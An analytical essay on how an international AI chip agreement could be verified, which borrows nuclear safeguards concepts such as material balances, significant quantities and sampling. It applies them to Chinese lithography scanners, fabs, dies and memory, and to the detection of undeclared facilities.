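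Forecasts of when China will overcome its remaining problems differ widely. The bank UBS expects high-volume production of immersion scanners within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). AI Futures Project, writing before the July reports, used the mid-2030s as its initial estimate for large-scale commercial use at 7 nanometres. One of its methods matches China's 2025 prototype to ASML's 2007 machines. ASML and its customers took another 8 to 11 years to reach the 7-nanometre milestones, so at the same pace China would reach them between 2033 and 2036.

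The two forecasts measure different things, since a factory can build many scanners before chipmakers can use them profitably at 7 nanometres. AI Futures Project also has little choice but to generalise from one company. Profitability is too strict a test for verification, though, because a government that wanted unmonitored chips could tolerate poor yields and high costs that would ruin a commercial fab.

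Foreign suppliers' records already miss much more of the other equipment in Chinese fabs. Chinese companies supplied 35% of the equipment Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share passed 40% in etching and deposition but was only 18% in lithography, mostly in tools for older chips and packaging. At least half the equipment in new fab capacity must now be domestic. The first premise is therefore already true of many etchers and deposition tools, while lithography is the main category that foreign records still cover almost completely.

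Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest scanner maker, is less advanced than its announcements suggest. In November 2026 it claimed that domestic suppliers provide more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking scanners, and that the equipment was moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The share of components sourced domestically is a poor measure of a scanner's performance, and the rest may include the hardest parts to make. Tom's Hardware reported that, as of August 2026, the most advanced scanner SMEE was shipping was a 90-nanometre model. AI Futures Project found that even this model had negligible sales. SMEE announced a 28-nanometre immersion scanner in 2023, but no fab has used it in production.

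### EUV light sources and the Shenzhen prototype

In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source that produces about 15 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts from ASML's production sources. The company says 90% of the components are domestic. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, writes that mass production is three to five years away and that power and long-term stability are still unsolved problems.

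Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that a better light source would solve only part of the problem, because a scanner also needs optics, precise stages to move the wafer and software to coordinate everything. Experts interviewed in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV scanner within a decade. They suspect announcements of progress are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade the United States that export controls are futile.

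A secret government project in Shenzhen has come closer to a complete machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype EUV scanner early that year. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made any working chips. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that it still had not exposed a wafer. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

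The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. It also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from DUV and EUV machines while a camera films each desk. The prototype's optics are its weakest area because the researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's.

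A new scanner built with parts from old ASML scanners is a worse problem for supplier-based verification than an ordinary home-built machine. ASML might have a complete record of each old scanner it sold and still not know that the parts were now inside a new one.

### Could a replication clause reach the Shenzhen machine?

Under the German–Brazilian nuclear agreement, plants using essentially the same process are presumed to be copies. If China had accepted a similar clause as a condition of buying ASML's DUV scanners, that clause would fit Aishengna's immersion scanners well, since ASML's immersion machines use the same process.

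The Shenzhen prototype would be a harder case. DUV scanners focus light through lenses, while EUV scanners use mirrors and much shorter wavelengths. China could argue that these are different processes and that nobody sold it an EUV machine to copy. The salvaged parts would weaken that argument, but only if the clause covered components as well as designs.

Germany and Brazil expected governments to report the technology they transferred, but nobody officially transferred EUV technology to China. The engineers brought their experience with them after leaving a private company. A new clause could cover knowledge taken without permission, but China would have to accept that its laboratory's work derived from ASML's.

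Even with perfect wording, someone would have to discover the machine, just as someone would have had to discover a secret copy in Brazil. According to Reuters, recruits worked under false names, and the government classified the project as a matter of national security. ASML said it could not control where former employees worked, and European privacy laws limit its ability to track them.

An independent design would fall outside the clause. Researchers at Tsinghua University have proposed making EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres around, whereas ASML fires lasers at droplets of molten tin. The idea is still academic, but a scanner built on it would produce its light through different physics. Even a state that used the tin method could say that its engineers had worked from scientific papers, since decades of published research describe the method and the nuclear clauses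 excluded information that was already public.

Drafters could avoid these arguments by covering any scanner that can print features below a certain size, whoever designed it. But the state would then in effect have accepted a territorial duty, because the machine's origin would no longer matter.

### What supplier records still cover

For now, China makes all its advanced chips with ASML lithography machines already installed there. According to American Affairs, SMIC pushes these machines beyond their intended capabilities to make Huawei's chips, often with low and inconsistent yields. The parties to an agreement that started in 2026 could therefore learn a great deal about China's existing capacity from suppliers, without waiting for a new inspectorate to search the country.

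The records would remain useful if states later agreed to declare all their tools. Suppose suppliers' lists show that a state received 180 scanners, but it declares only 172. The state would have to explain the other eight. It might have scrapped them, sold them abroad or dismantled them for parts, and inspectors could ask for evidence of what happened to each one. Some gaps would have innocent explanations, because old machines change hands often. Reuters found ASML lithography equipment for sale at auctions in China as recently as October 2025.

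Records of component sales could help inspectors check declarations of home-built machines. If a state declared five new scanners but had imported enough specialised Japanese parts for twelve, inspectors would have a reason to look for the other seven. Intermediaries can disguise such purchases, and the check will get weaker as Chinese suppliers replace the remaining foreign parts. Even complete supplier records could show only that a declaration had left out an imported machine or part, not that it included every machine the state had built.

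## What an inspectorate would count in place of nuclear material

An agreement that requires a state to declare everything on its territory has to define "everything". Comprehensive safeguards define it as nuclear material, which every nuclear weapon needs and inspectors can measure. A chip agreement would need an equivalent, which could be lithography scanners, processed wafers, finished dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging capacity or packaged chips.

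### Testing the candidates

A good accounting unit would be something needed to make or use AI chips, easy to count and hard to replace with something else. It would last long enough for the records to stay meaningful. Inspectors could tell it apart from harmless goods, and it would leave traces if a state hid it. The table gives rough judgements against these criteria, with plutonium for comparison.

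| Unit | Necessary | Countable | Hard to replace | Durable | Distinct from harmless goods | Leaves traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Yes, or enriched uranium | Yes, with measurement error | Yes | Thousands of years | Yes | Radiation and particles |
| Lithography scanner | Yes | Yes, as large single machines | EUV yes, DUV less so | Many years | No | Size, servicing, spare parts |
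| Processed wafer | Yes | Yes, inside the fab | Yes | Months, until cut | Only by its design | Few outside the fab |
| Finished die | Yes | Yes, with testing | Partly, by more old dies | Years | Partly, by size and layout | Few |
| HBM | For leading chips | Yes | Partly | Years | Mostly | Few after sale |
| Packaging capacity | For leading chips | Poorly, as it is a rate | Partly | Many years | Mostly | Buildings and equipment |
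| Packaged chip | Yes | Yes, by serial number | Partly, by more old chips | A few years | Mostly | Few |

Lithography scanners are the easiest items to count and the hardest to hide, but most of the chips they print are harmless. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Apple alone probably used more wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre processes than the four largest AI chip designers together. An inspectorate could therefore use the number of scanners to work out the most AI chips a state could make, but not how many it actually makes.

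HBM and advanced packaging go almost entirely into AI chips, so counting them is a much better way to distinguish those chips from other products. But memory is easy to stockpile. Epoch AI notes that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, as new American export controls were closing off the market. At six stacks a chip, that would be enough for more than a million chips, and an inspectorate that started work today would have to find out what happened to those stacks. Designers can also avoid HBM by using ordinary memory or building more memory into the die, although this makes the chip slower.

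The ultimate purpose of an agreement is to control packaged chips, each of which can carry a serial number. But chips leave little evidence behind, and an inspector who wipes a cloth over an empty server room will find nothing comparable to uranium dust. Scher and Thiergart also warn that lost or stolen chips would be hard to find because, from a distance, they look like any other computer equipment.

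An AI chip is also harder to define than plutonium. Scher and Thiergart borrow the American export-control definition, which relies on a chip's performance, its performance per unit of area, and whether the seller markets it for data centres. The United States had to revise this definition after the original version proved difficult to apply to a changing market. Scher and colleagues find today's AI chips easy to recognise by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, but they see no clear boundary between AI chips and others. A state could evade the definition by designing a chip that falls just outside it.

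### A wafer balance

An imaginary fab can show how accurate chip accounts might be. It prints only AI dies, on 10,000 wafers a month. Each wafer has room for 64 candidate dies of 800 square millimetres, and half of them work. In a year the fab makes

10,000 × 12 × 64 × 0.5 = 3,840,000 good dies.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 976,000 wafers from its 3- and 5-nanometre families in the last quarter of 2025, more than thirty times what this fab would make in a quarter. Epoch AI estimates yields on such processes at 50% to 85%, with larger dies at the lower end.

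Suppose the true yield is 50% but the operator reports 45%. It declares 3,456,000 good dies and keeps the other 384,000. Underreporting the yield by five percentage points hides 384,000 dies whatever the true yield, because that is 5% of the 7.68 million candidate dies.

In the earlier example of a large reprocessing plant, the material balance had an uncertainty of 1%, or 80 kg of plutonium. The missing dies are 10% of the fab's good output, so the chip account looks ten times worse. But the plutonium uncertainty comes from measurement, and even an honest operator cannot eliminate it. A fab tests its dies and knows how many passed. The 384,000 missing dies come from a false report, which inspectors could expose if they accounted for the failures too:

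good dies + failed dies = 64 × wafers processed.

All of these are whole numbers, so if inspectors could count the scrap and confirm that it was scrap, they could in principle close the balance exactly, as they do with fuel assemblies at a reactor.

A die in the scrap bin may still be useful to a government that wants unmonitored chips, because manufacturers often switch off the faulty part of a large die and sell the rest as a slower product. To confirm that rejected dies cannot be used, inspectors would have to test a sample or watch the operator destroy them.

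The accounts should be more precise at the packaging stage. Epoch AI assumes that the mature version of TSMC's advanced packaging succeeds 95% to 99% of the time. If the fab sent all its good dies to be packaged one to a chip, misstating the success rate by one percentage point would hide about 38,000 chips. Inspectors would still need to see the failed packages, because each one uses up a good die and its memory.

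Inspectors would also need to count unsold dies and finished chips, which they would miss if they checked only sales. Epoch AI assumes that about 30% of Nvidia's unfinished inventory consists of dies that have not yet entered packaging. Nvidia also had roughly 700,000 finished H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites.

Nobody can construct such a balance from outside the fab. Epoch AI estimates wafer numbers by dividing TSMC's revenue by an assumed price per wafer. For the 3-nanometre family in the first quarter of 2025, it estimates 244,000 wafers, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 215,000. In the imaginary fab, the difference of 29,000 wafers would amount to more than 900,000 good AI dies.

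### Four hard cases

An operator could use a DUV scanner to print phone processors during the day, then load different masks and print AI dies at night. The scanner is on the state's list and has not moved, so the equipment count balances. If the operator declares the night's wafers as phone wafers, the wafer count balances too. At a fab with the same wafer output and AI yield as the imaginary fab, diverting 5% of the wafers would produce 192,000 AI dies a year.

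The same scanner can print both phone processors and AI chips. The products differ in die size, with a phone processor typically about an eighth the size of an AI die, and AI dies also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. An inspectorate would therefore have to link its count of scanners or wafers to a record of what the fab prints. Scher and colleagues would leave trade in "non-AI" chipmaking equipment unrestricted between members of their agreement, but this scanner belongs in both categories. The rule would have to depend on what a machine can do, regardless of its owner's stated purpose.

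When a state removes a scanner from its list and says it dismantled the machine, the optics may already be inside another scanner, as happened with parts of the Shenzhen prototype. Nuclear safeguards address the equivalent problem by keeping material in the accounts until nobody can practicably recover it. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI chips. A broken or surplus chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage its components without permission.

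Their draft has no matching rule for scanners, though it would provide for oversight when a whole chip plant closes or changes purpose. Baker considers that a state might divert chipmaking machines from a site meant to destroy them. An agreement could address this by listing a scanner's optics, light source and wafer stages under separate serial numbers, and keeping each part on the list until inspectors saw it destroyed. After a second-hand sale, the entries would move to the new owner.

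A university or research institute may run a scanner slowly and sell nothing. The nuclear rules exempt small holdings, and a similar exemption seems reasonable here, but the limit would have to be very low. Fabs move wafers in standard boxes of 25. At the imaginary fab's yield, one box holds 800 good AI dies, about as many as a state would need to break the strictest of the proposed training limits in a month.

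The laboratory would still need memory and packaging, which justifies lighter inspection but not leaving the scanner off the list. The Shenzhen EUV prototype has made no chips, so an account based on output would record nothing for it until it worked, whereas a list of machines would include it years earlier.

Scher and colleagues measure different chips on one scale, the H100-equivalent, much as the IAEA uses effective kilograms for nuclear material. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has just under a third of the H100's peak speed, so it takes 51 A100s to match 16 H100s.

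Their limit on unmonitored clusters also covers memory, at 1,280 gigabytes. Seventeen A100s with 80 gigabytes each would exceed that, though they are only as fast as five or six H100s. Clusters of old chips therefore reach the memory limit well before the speed limit. Fifty-four gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each would also exceed the memory limit, if the agreement counted gaming cards as AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such cards out of their analysis. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice an attempt to pool large numbers of them, and that monitoring them all could seriously intrude on people's privacy.

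### A significant quantity of chips

The chip equivalent of a significant quantity would be the smallest stock of chips with which a state could break the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly start from the principle that a control regime must cover any capacity large enough for a violation.

For a limit on training, the number of chips that counts as significant depends on how long a state is willing to wait. Half as many chips can complete the same training run if they run for twice as long, whereas half a significant quantity of plutonium does not become enough for a bomb when a state takes twice the time. The parties to an agreement therefore have to choose a time period before they can choose a number of chips.

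If the period is 30 days and an H100 achieves half its peak speed, the answer depends on the limit, and proposed limits differ by a factor of 1,000. In the list compiled by Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would set the limit at 10²⁵, and proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre would set it at 10²⁷. The last column of the table shows how many significant quantities the imaginary fab could hide by misstating its yield by five points, if each die performed like an H100.

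| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in 30 days | Significant quantities in 384,000 dies |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | about 770 | about 500 |
| 10²⁵ operations | about 7,700 | about 50 |
| 10²⁷ operations | about 770,000 | about half of one |

The uncertainty at the large reprocessing plant was ten significant quantities. Wafer accounts could therefore be far worse or far better than plutonium accounts, depending on the limit, which governments would have to negotiate. Under the strictest limit, inspectors relying on yield alone would need to know the yield to within a hundredth of a percentage point, so it would be better for them to count the dies.

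A state could spread its hidden chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers could split a large training run between, say, 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, and suggest that a government could easily afford this even if it cost 30% more. A significant quantity should therefore apply to the total number of unmonitored chips in a state. Fifty clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to be exempt from monitoring under Scher and colleagues' draft, would also add up to 800 chips. The draft prohibits owners from combining such clusters or using them for prohibited training, but inspectors would have to detect violations.

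### A quantity that shrinks

The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly, but the number of chips that counts as a significant quantity would fall as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues estimate, the 770,000 chips in the last row of the table would become about 260,000 after one year and 29,000 after three. The chips that the fab could hide, now half a significant quantity, would amount to one and a half significant quantities within a year, even if nothing at the fab changed.

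Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A fixed timetable for lowering the threshold could not anticipate such a jump. Their draft lets the head of the agreement's technical body change the permitted cluster size immediately if delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which would slow the decline in the computation needed if the restriction worked.

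Ageing helps inspectors somewhat, because a hidden stock of AI chips typically wears out within a few years, whereas hidden plutonium keeps for millennia. Baker suggests that a required period in storage could make old chips unusable or obsolete before they are destroyed. But a chip that is obsolete for a commercial developer may still be dangerous. After three years of algorithmic progress at the recent rate, an old chip that still runs can do what 27 of the same chips could do when it was new. Scher and colleagues' rule of counting retired chips until they are destroyed therefore seems safer than relying on age.

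An agreement could tolerate a larger hidden stock of chips if governments cared only about the most capable systems at any given time. Scher and Thiergart point out that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips. Governments with that aim could therefore concentrate on the largest owners. If they worry instead that any system above a fixed level of capability could cause a catastrophe, the significant quantity has to keep falling as algorithms improve.

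### How soon inspectors would have to notice

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the conversion times behind the IAEA's detection deadlines leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. A detection deadline for chips should cover the training run as well as the manufacturing, because the run is the violation. Once the run ends, the state has a trained model that it can copy and hide, and confiscating the chips will not undo that.

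Warning time would depend on whether a state diverted wafers or packaged chips. In its detailed methodology, Epoch AI assumes that a chip is sold about ten weeks after its wafer is finished, with a range of eight to 14 weeks. Its shorter analysis uses 16 weeks. On the ten-week estimate, a state that diverted wafers would need roughly ten weeks plus the time to install and run the chips. If it diverted packaged chips, it would only need to install and run them. These are commercial timings, and a government in a hurry might be faster, so inspectors should plan for less warning.

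The more chips a state diverts, the less time inspectors have. With 384,000 chips, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 60 days at the assumed speed. A state with twice as many could finish it in about 30 days.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would require states to update their chip registers at least every 90 days. A state could divert 770 H100s just after one update and finish a run of 10²⁴ operations long before the next. The register alone would be inadequate, but the draft combines it with continuous monitoring of chips in declared facilities and 14 days' notice before a state moves any. States could update a list of scanners less often, because a state that diverted a scanner would have to install it and print wafers with it before anyone could package a chip.

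### What the existing proposals would count

Scher and Thiergart would prioritise tracking chips over tracking data centres, partly because small data centres are hard to find. They cite an estimate that more than 80% of data centre power goes to work other than AI, so inspecting every data centre would intrude on many owners who have no AI chips. By contrast, fewer than 20 fabs make the leading AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centre construction as a second source of information.

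The case against relying on inspectors to detect hidden data centres is strong, but the case for counting chips instead depends more on current conditions. Inspectors can follow a chip from its factory only if they know about the factory. As China builds more of its own chipmaking equipment, a complete count of chips will increasingly require a count of the tools that make them.

Scher and colleagues already treat equipment more strictly than chips. Under their draft, members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but every transfer of equipment for making AI chips would need the agreement of the United States and China, because chips age within a few years while a factory can keep producing them for many. They worry that a state could join, build up an industry and then withdraw, so the draft also allows a cap on annual chip production.

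That reasoning supports counting scanners, but transfer restrictions do not cover scanners that a state builds and keeps at home. The draft would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor, which would in principle cover home-built scanners. It does not require states to provide a register of installed tools alongside their register of chips.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) borrows more directly from nuclear accounting. It examines 24 of the IAEA's tools, including the physical inventory listing, an itemised report of all the nuclear material at a facility. Krawec's version is a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory, networking and cooling systems. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand it.

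Even with such a body, the list would provide only part of a balance. It gives the closing stock at each data centre, but inspectors also need to know how many chips left the fabs. Krawec does not extend the idea to fabs, where it might work better because there are far fewer fabs than data centres.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls for one register of critical chipmaking components and another of chip production and sales. Baker's hypothetical agreement similarly has states report both their AI chips and the machines that make them. Keeping both accounts seems the best approach, because a count of packaged chips, converted into H100-equivalents, is the closest match for kilograms of plutonium, and a list of lithography scanners helps inspectors judge whether that count could be complete.

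Inspectors could use memory as a third check. Suppose a state declares 150,000 new AI chips with six HBM stacks each, while memory makers' and importers' records show that it obtained 1.2 million stacks. The declared chips account for 900,000. Packaging failures at the rates Epoch AI assumes would account for fewer than 50,000 more. The other 250,000 or so could be in a warehouse, or in more than 40,000 undeclared chips.

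## Declaring and inspecting tools and fabs across a whole state

Inspectors who found a discrepancy like the 250,000 unexplained memory stacks would know that something was wrong but not where to look. To investigate, they would need a list of the places where a state can make chips and the right to visit them. A chip agreement could borrow both from nuclear safeguards, in three layers.

| Layer | What happens | What inspectors could conclude | What stays open |
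|---|---|---|---|
| Initial declaration | The state lists every covered tool, fab and tool factory, whoever built it | Whether the list agrees with itself and with suppliers' records | Whether the list is true and complete |
| Routine inspection | Inspectors check tools and output at the declared sites | Whether the entries are correct, with a known chance of error | Anything the state left out |
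| Complementary access | Inspectors visit toolmakers, component makers, laboratories and suspect sites | Whether they have found any sign of undeclared tools or fabs | A fab that nobody suspects |

The design is hypothetical. Most of its parts come from separate proposals, and some of those concern data centres, not fabs.

### The initial declaration

A state cannot declare its covered tools until the agreement defines them. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) criticises current export controls for relying on the generation of chip a scanner is meant for, or on the buyer's stated use. Chinese chipmakers have bought machines meant for older chips and used them to print chips with much finer features. The report recommends a test based on measurable features: the wavelength of the light, the aperture of the lens, whether the machine uses immersion, and how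 accurately it aligns each layer with the last. The test is meant to tighten restrictions on sales to China, but it would also suit a declaration because it applies in the same way to Dutch and Chinese scanners.

The state would report the maker, model, serial number, location and condition of each scanner, including those in storage, in laboratories or awaiting repair. Etchers and deposition tools are more numerous and harder to link to AI chips, so the state might report only how many each fab has. It would also supply floor plans, and it would report a new fab when it decided to build one, as states with nuclear plants have had to do since 1992.

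The declaration should include tool factories because they make the home-built machines. The Additional Protocol requires states to report the yearly output of centrifuge workshops but does not track each centrifuge. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a stronger precedent. Baker notes that it provided for continuous monitoring of the areas where Iran made centrifuges and stored spare ones, though nearly all of the deal's unusual measures were due to expire after 10 to 25 years.

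With the factories included, inspectors could draw up a balance for scanners:

expected stock = opening stock + imports + home production − exports − machines destroyed.

Suppose a state starts with 180 scanners, imports 12, builds 25, exports 5 and destroys 4. It should then have 208, so if it declares 205, it has to explain the missing three. Scanners are counted in whole numbers, so the balance has none of the measurement error that makes plutonium accounts difficult.

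The weak point is domestic production, because foreign suppliers can confirm the 12 imports but only the state knows how many machines its own factories finished. If the state leaves a scanner out of both the factory's output and the fab's equipment list, the declared figures still balance.

### How many scanners inspectors would check

Inspectors rarely check every item in a large inventory. They choose a sample at random, large enough to give them a good chance of finding at least one false entry if there are enough false entries to matter. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, set out the IAEA's rule for items that are missing altogether:

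n = N(1 − b^(1/d)), rounded up.

Here N is the number of entries on the list, d is the number of false entries, b is the accepted chance of missing all of them, and n is the number of entries to check. A sample of n entries misses any one false entry with a probability of 1 − n/N, so it misses all d with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

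If a state declares 200 scanners, 10 entries are false and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching at least one, then b is 0.1 and

n = 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) = 200 × 0.206 = 41.1,

so they check 42. The approximation is slightly cautious, since an exact calculation gives 41. Lee and colleagues found the same tendency when they compared the two methods on the inventory of a nuclear fuel plant.

The sample grows quickly as the number of false entries falls:

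| False entries among 200 | Scanners to check for a 90% chance |
|---|---|
| 20 | 22 |
| 10 | 42 |
| 5 | 74 |
| 1 | 180 |

The row that applies depends on how many scanners a state would need for a violation. The IAEA sets d at the number of items that would yield a significant quantity of nuclear material, as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. In the earlier illustration, a single home-built scanner could support 200,000 AI dies a year, far more than the about 770 chips that would matter under the strictest proposed training limit. So d would be 1, and inspectors might as well check all 200 scanners. Checking every scanner looks manageable even for a large country, since the American Enterprise Institute estimates that China has several hundred DUV machines. Sampling would save more work with etchers, or with rejected dies in a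 scrap store.

The rule also assumes that every false entry is false in the same way, but the IAEA uses different measurements to detect a missing item and an item with some of its material removed. Inspectors could confirm from a serial number that a scanner's frame was present, but they would have to see the machine run, or check its main components, to know that it still worked.

Inspectors cannot find an undeclared scanner by sampling from the state's list of declared ones. Suppose the state owns 205 scanners and accurately declares 200 of them. Inspectors will find nothing wrong whether they check 42 of the declared scanners or all 200, because the other five are not on the list. To find those five, inspectors have to look at places and records outside the list.

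### Under-reported output at a declared fab

Baker's 2023 study has an appendix on how inspectors could verify a state's accounts of AI chips. The appendix is meant to show that methods previously used in arms control could do most of this verification, and is explicitly not a policy recommendation. It considers three ways to make chips in secret: underreporting output, adding undeclared tools to a declared fab, and building an undeclared fab.

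Baker suggests guarding against under-reported output by putting instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supplies, checking the fab's purchases of materials, and permanently monitoring what leaves the site.

Instruments such as a scanner's exposure counter could reveal small discrepancies in a fab's output. The imaginary fab from the earlier example prints 120,000 wafers a year with 50 immersion exposures each, so its scanners should record 6 million exposures. If the counters show 6.12 million, the extra 2% is equivalent to 2,400 wafers, or 76,800 good AI dies.

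Those exposures could easily be legitimate, because fabs run test wafers and strip and reprint misaligned layers. Yet 76,800 chips would be about 100 significant quantities under a training limit of 10²⁴ operations, 10 under a limit of 10²⁵, and only a tenth of one under a limit of 10²⁷. Under a strict agreement, inspectors who relied on the counters alone would face either frequent false alarms or large undetected losses, so they would also have to count wafers into and out of the line and account for the scrap.

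Monitoring exits has a precedent in the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Under the treaty, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses the case to introduce a review of 33 arms control treaties. The method suits missiles better than dies, because a missile needs a truck, while 800 good dies fit in one wafer box. At a fab, inspectors would have to follow the boxes inside the building as well as watch the gate.

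A fab's own production database would be the best evidence of past output, provided nobody had altered it. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Naci Cankaya suggests that TSMC publish a hash of its records now. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. TSMC could keep the records secret and, if an agreement later required it to hand them over, prove that it had not changed them since publishing the hash. The hash would not show that the records were accurate to begin with, but a company has less reason to falsify them before an agreement exists.

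### Undeclared tools in a declared fab

To find undeclared machines, inspectors would walk through the fab with the equipment list, compare the building with its declared design, and monitor purchases and deliveries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes the same kind of design check for data centres, to make sure they have no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

Floor plans also matter because neighbouring buildings can operate as one fab. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack a Mole* describes two neighbouring SMIC buildings connected by an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. For production purposes they are one fab, but American export controls treat them as two and restrict only one. A territorial agreement would need to define a fab by where its wafers can go. Otherwise a state could declare each building accurately and still give a misleading picture of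 the whole.

Inspectors have a good chance of closing this route. A scanner is one of the largest machines in a fab, and the operator has to install and calibrate it on site. If inspectors could enter at two hours' notice, as they can at nuclear sites under the Additional Protocol, the operator would have no time to remove a lithography line.

Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection of fabs as highly feasible and think it could start within a year. The inspections would include cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. Inspectors could also live on site. According to Scher (2026) in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, the US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

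In Plan A, a scenario the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China send auditors to each other's chip factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the chip supply is easy to control because only a few factories can make AI chips. That is a reasonable description of the factories outsiders know about, but auditors inside them could not confirm that there were no others.

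Closed fabs would also need occasional checks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring for this. These methods are much better for confirming that a known plant is idle than for finding an unknown one.

### Undeclared fabs and the missing swipe sample

Baker lists three ways to detect undeclared fabs: satellites and other national intelligence, records of what fab suppliers sell, and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspect site at another party's request.

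Chipmaking differs most from nuclear work in the traces it leaves. Inspectors who wiped cloths over surfaces in Iran's Kalaye Electric workshop found enriched uranium even after the building had been renovated. In a fab whose tools had been removed, the cloths would pick up silicon dust and traces of industrial chemicals. These might show that somebody had made chips there, but not what kind, because AI processors leave the same residue as chips for washing machines.

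Inspectors would therefore have to arrive while the fab was still working, guided by evidence gathered outside it. Several kinds of evidence are available, but none is as specific as a uranium particle.

Satellites can spot a full-size fab, which is a very large building with heavy foundations, its own water treatment and a big electricity supply. The best figures on how reliably they can do this come from data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images but missed all four below that size. It relied on cooling equipment, which many factories also have. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats such images as one of several layers of verification.

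Electricity records can reveal much smaller loads. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether American utilities could find a cluster of 16 AI chips, which would draw about 26 kilowatts in total. The method resembles a material balance. The power entering a branch of the grid should equal the sum of the customers' meter readings plus small losses, so any remainder points to a hidden load. In the early 2010s, Canadian cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from the utility BC Hydro, at up to about 4,000 sites. BC Hydro compared the readings of about 9,000 devices and cut the theft by more than 80%.

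A government's secret fab, however, could pay its electricity bills, so the balance would show no gap, and the utility holding the records might answer to the government hiding the fab. Parshall is mainly concerned with private evaders and leaves out power generated off the grid. Parshall also finds that loads behind the meter of a large industrial site need physical inspection. About fifty American industrial sites average 150 megawatts or more, including some semiconductor fabs. Water records have the same weaknesses. Fabs use a great deal of very pure water, but so do other industries, and local suppliers provide the figures.

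**Materials and procurement.** A fab keeps buying blank wafers, masks, light-sensitive coatings and very pure gases for as long as it runs. Every chipmaker buys these things, so a single purchase is weak evidence of an undeclared fab. Inspectors can compare a state's total supply with what its declared fabs could have used. If the gap is too large for stockpiles to explain, they can ask where the material went.

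Questions about imports have exposed inconsistencies in governments' accounts before. Baker recounts that Syria told the IAEA a suspicious shipment was for radiation therapy rooms at hospitals, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration. The 2015 Iran deal went further by requiring Iran to seek approval through the UN Security Council for a wide range of nuclear-related imports.

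A search for chip tools would have to include the second-hand market. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that parts for the secret EUV prototype came from used scanners, often bought at Chinese auctions through platforms such as Alibaba's. Complementary access to auction houses, refurbishers and makers of optics could uncover purchases missing from a fab's own records. It would also have to cover Chinese parts makers, because foreign records don't include their domestic sales.

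**Staff.** IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* says that running a fab and developing its tools take many engineers with years of hands-on experience. If such engineers disappeared from normal careers, that could be a clue to a covert project, and any of them might talk. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers and their families asylum, and copying the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and Thiergart think that international regulations with whistleblower programmes "may be sufficient" to detect a covert chip supply chain, because building one appears so difficult. That seems optimistic for a country where an engineer who spoke to foreigners would risk a long prison sentence.

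A teardown of an AI chip in use can show how it was made. Engineers cut the chip open, measure its features under a microscope and compare them with the processes of known fabs. In 2022 the Canadian firm TechInsights did this with a bitcoin-mining chip and found that SMIC had reached the 7-nanometre class.

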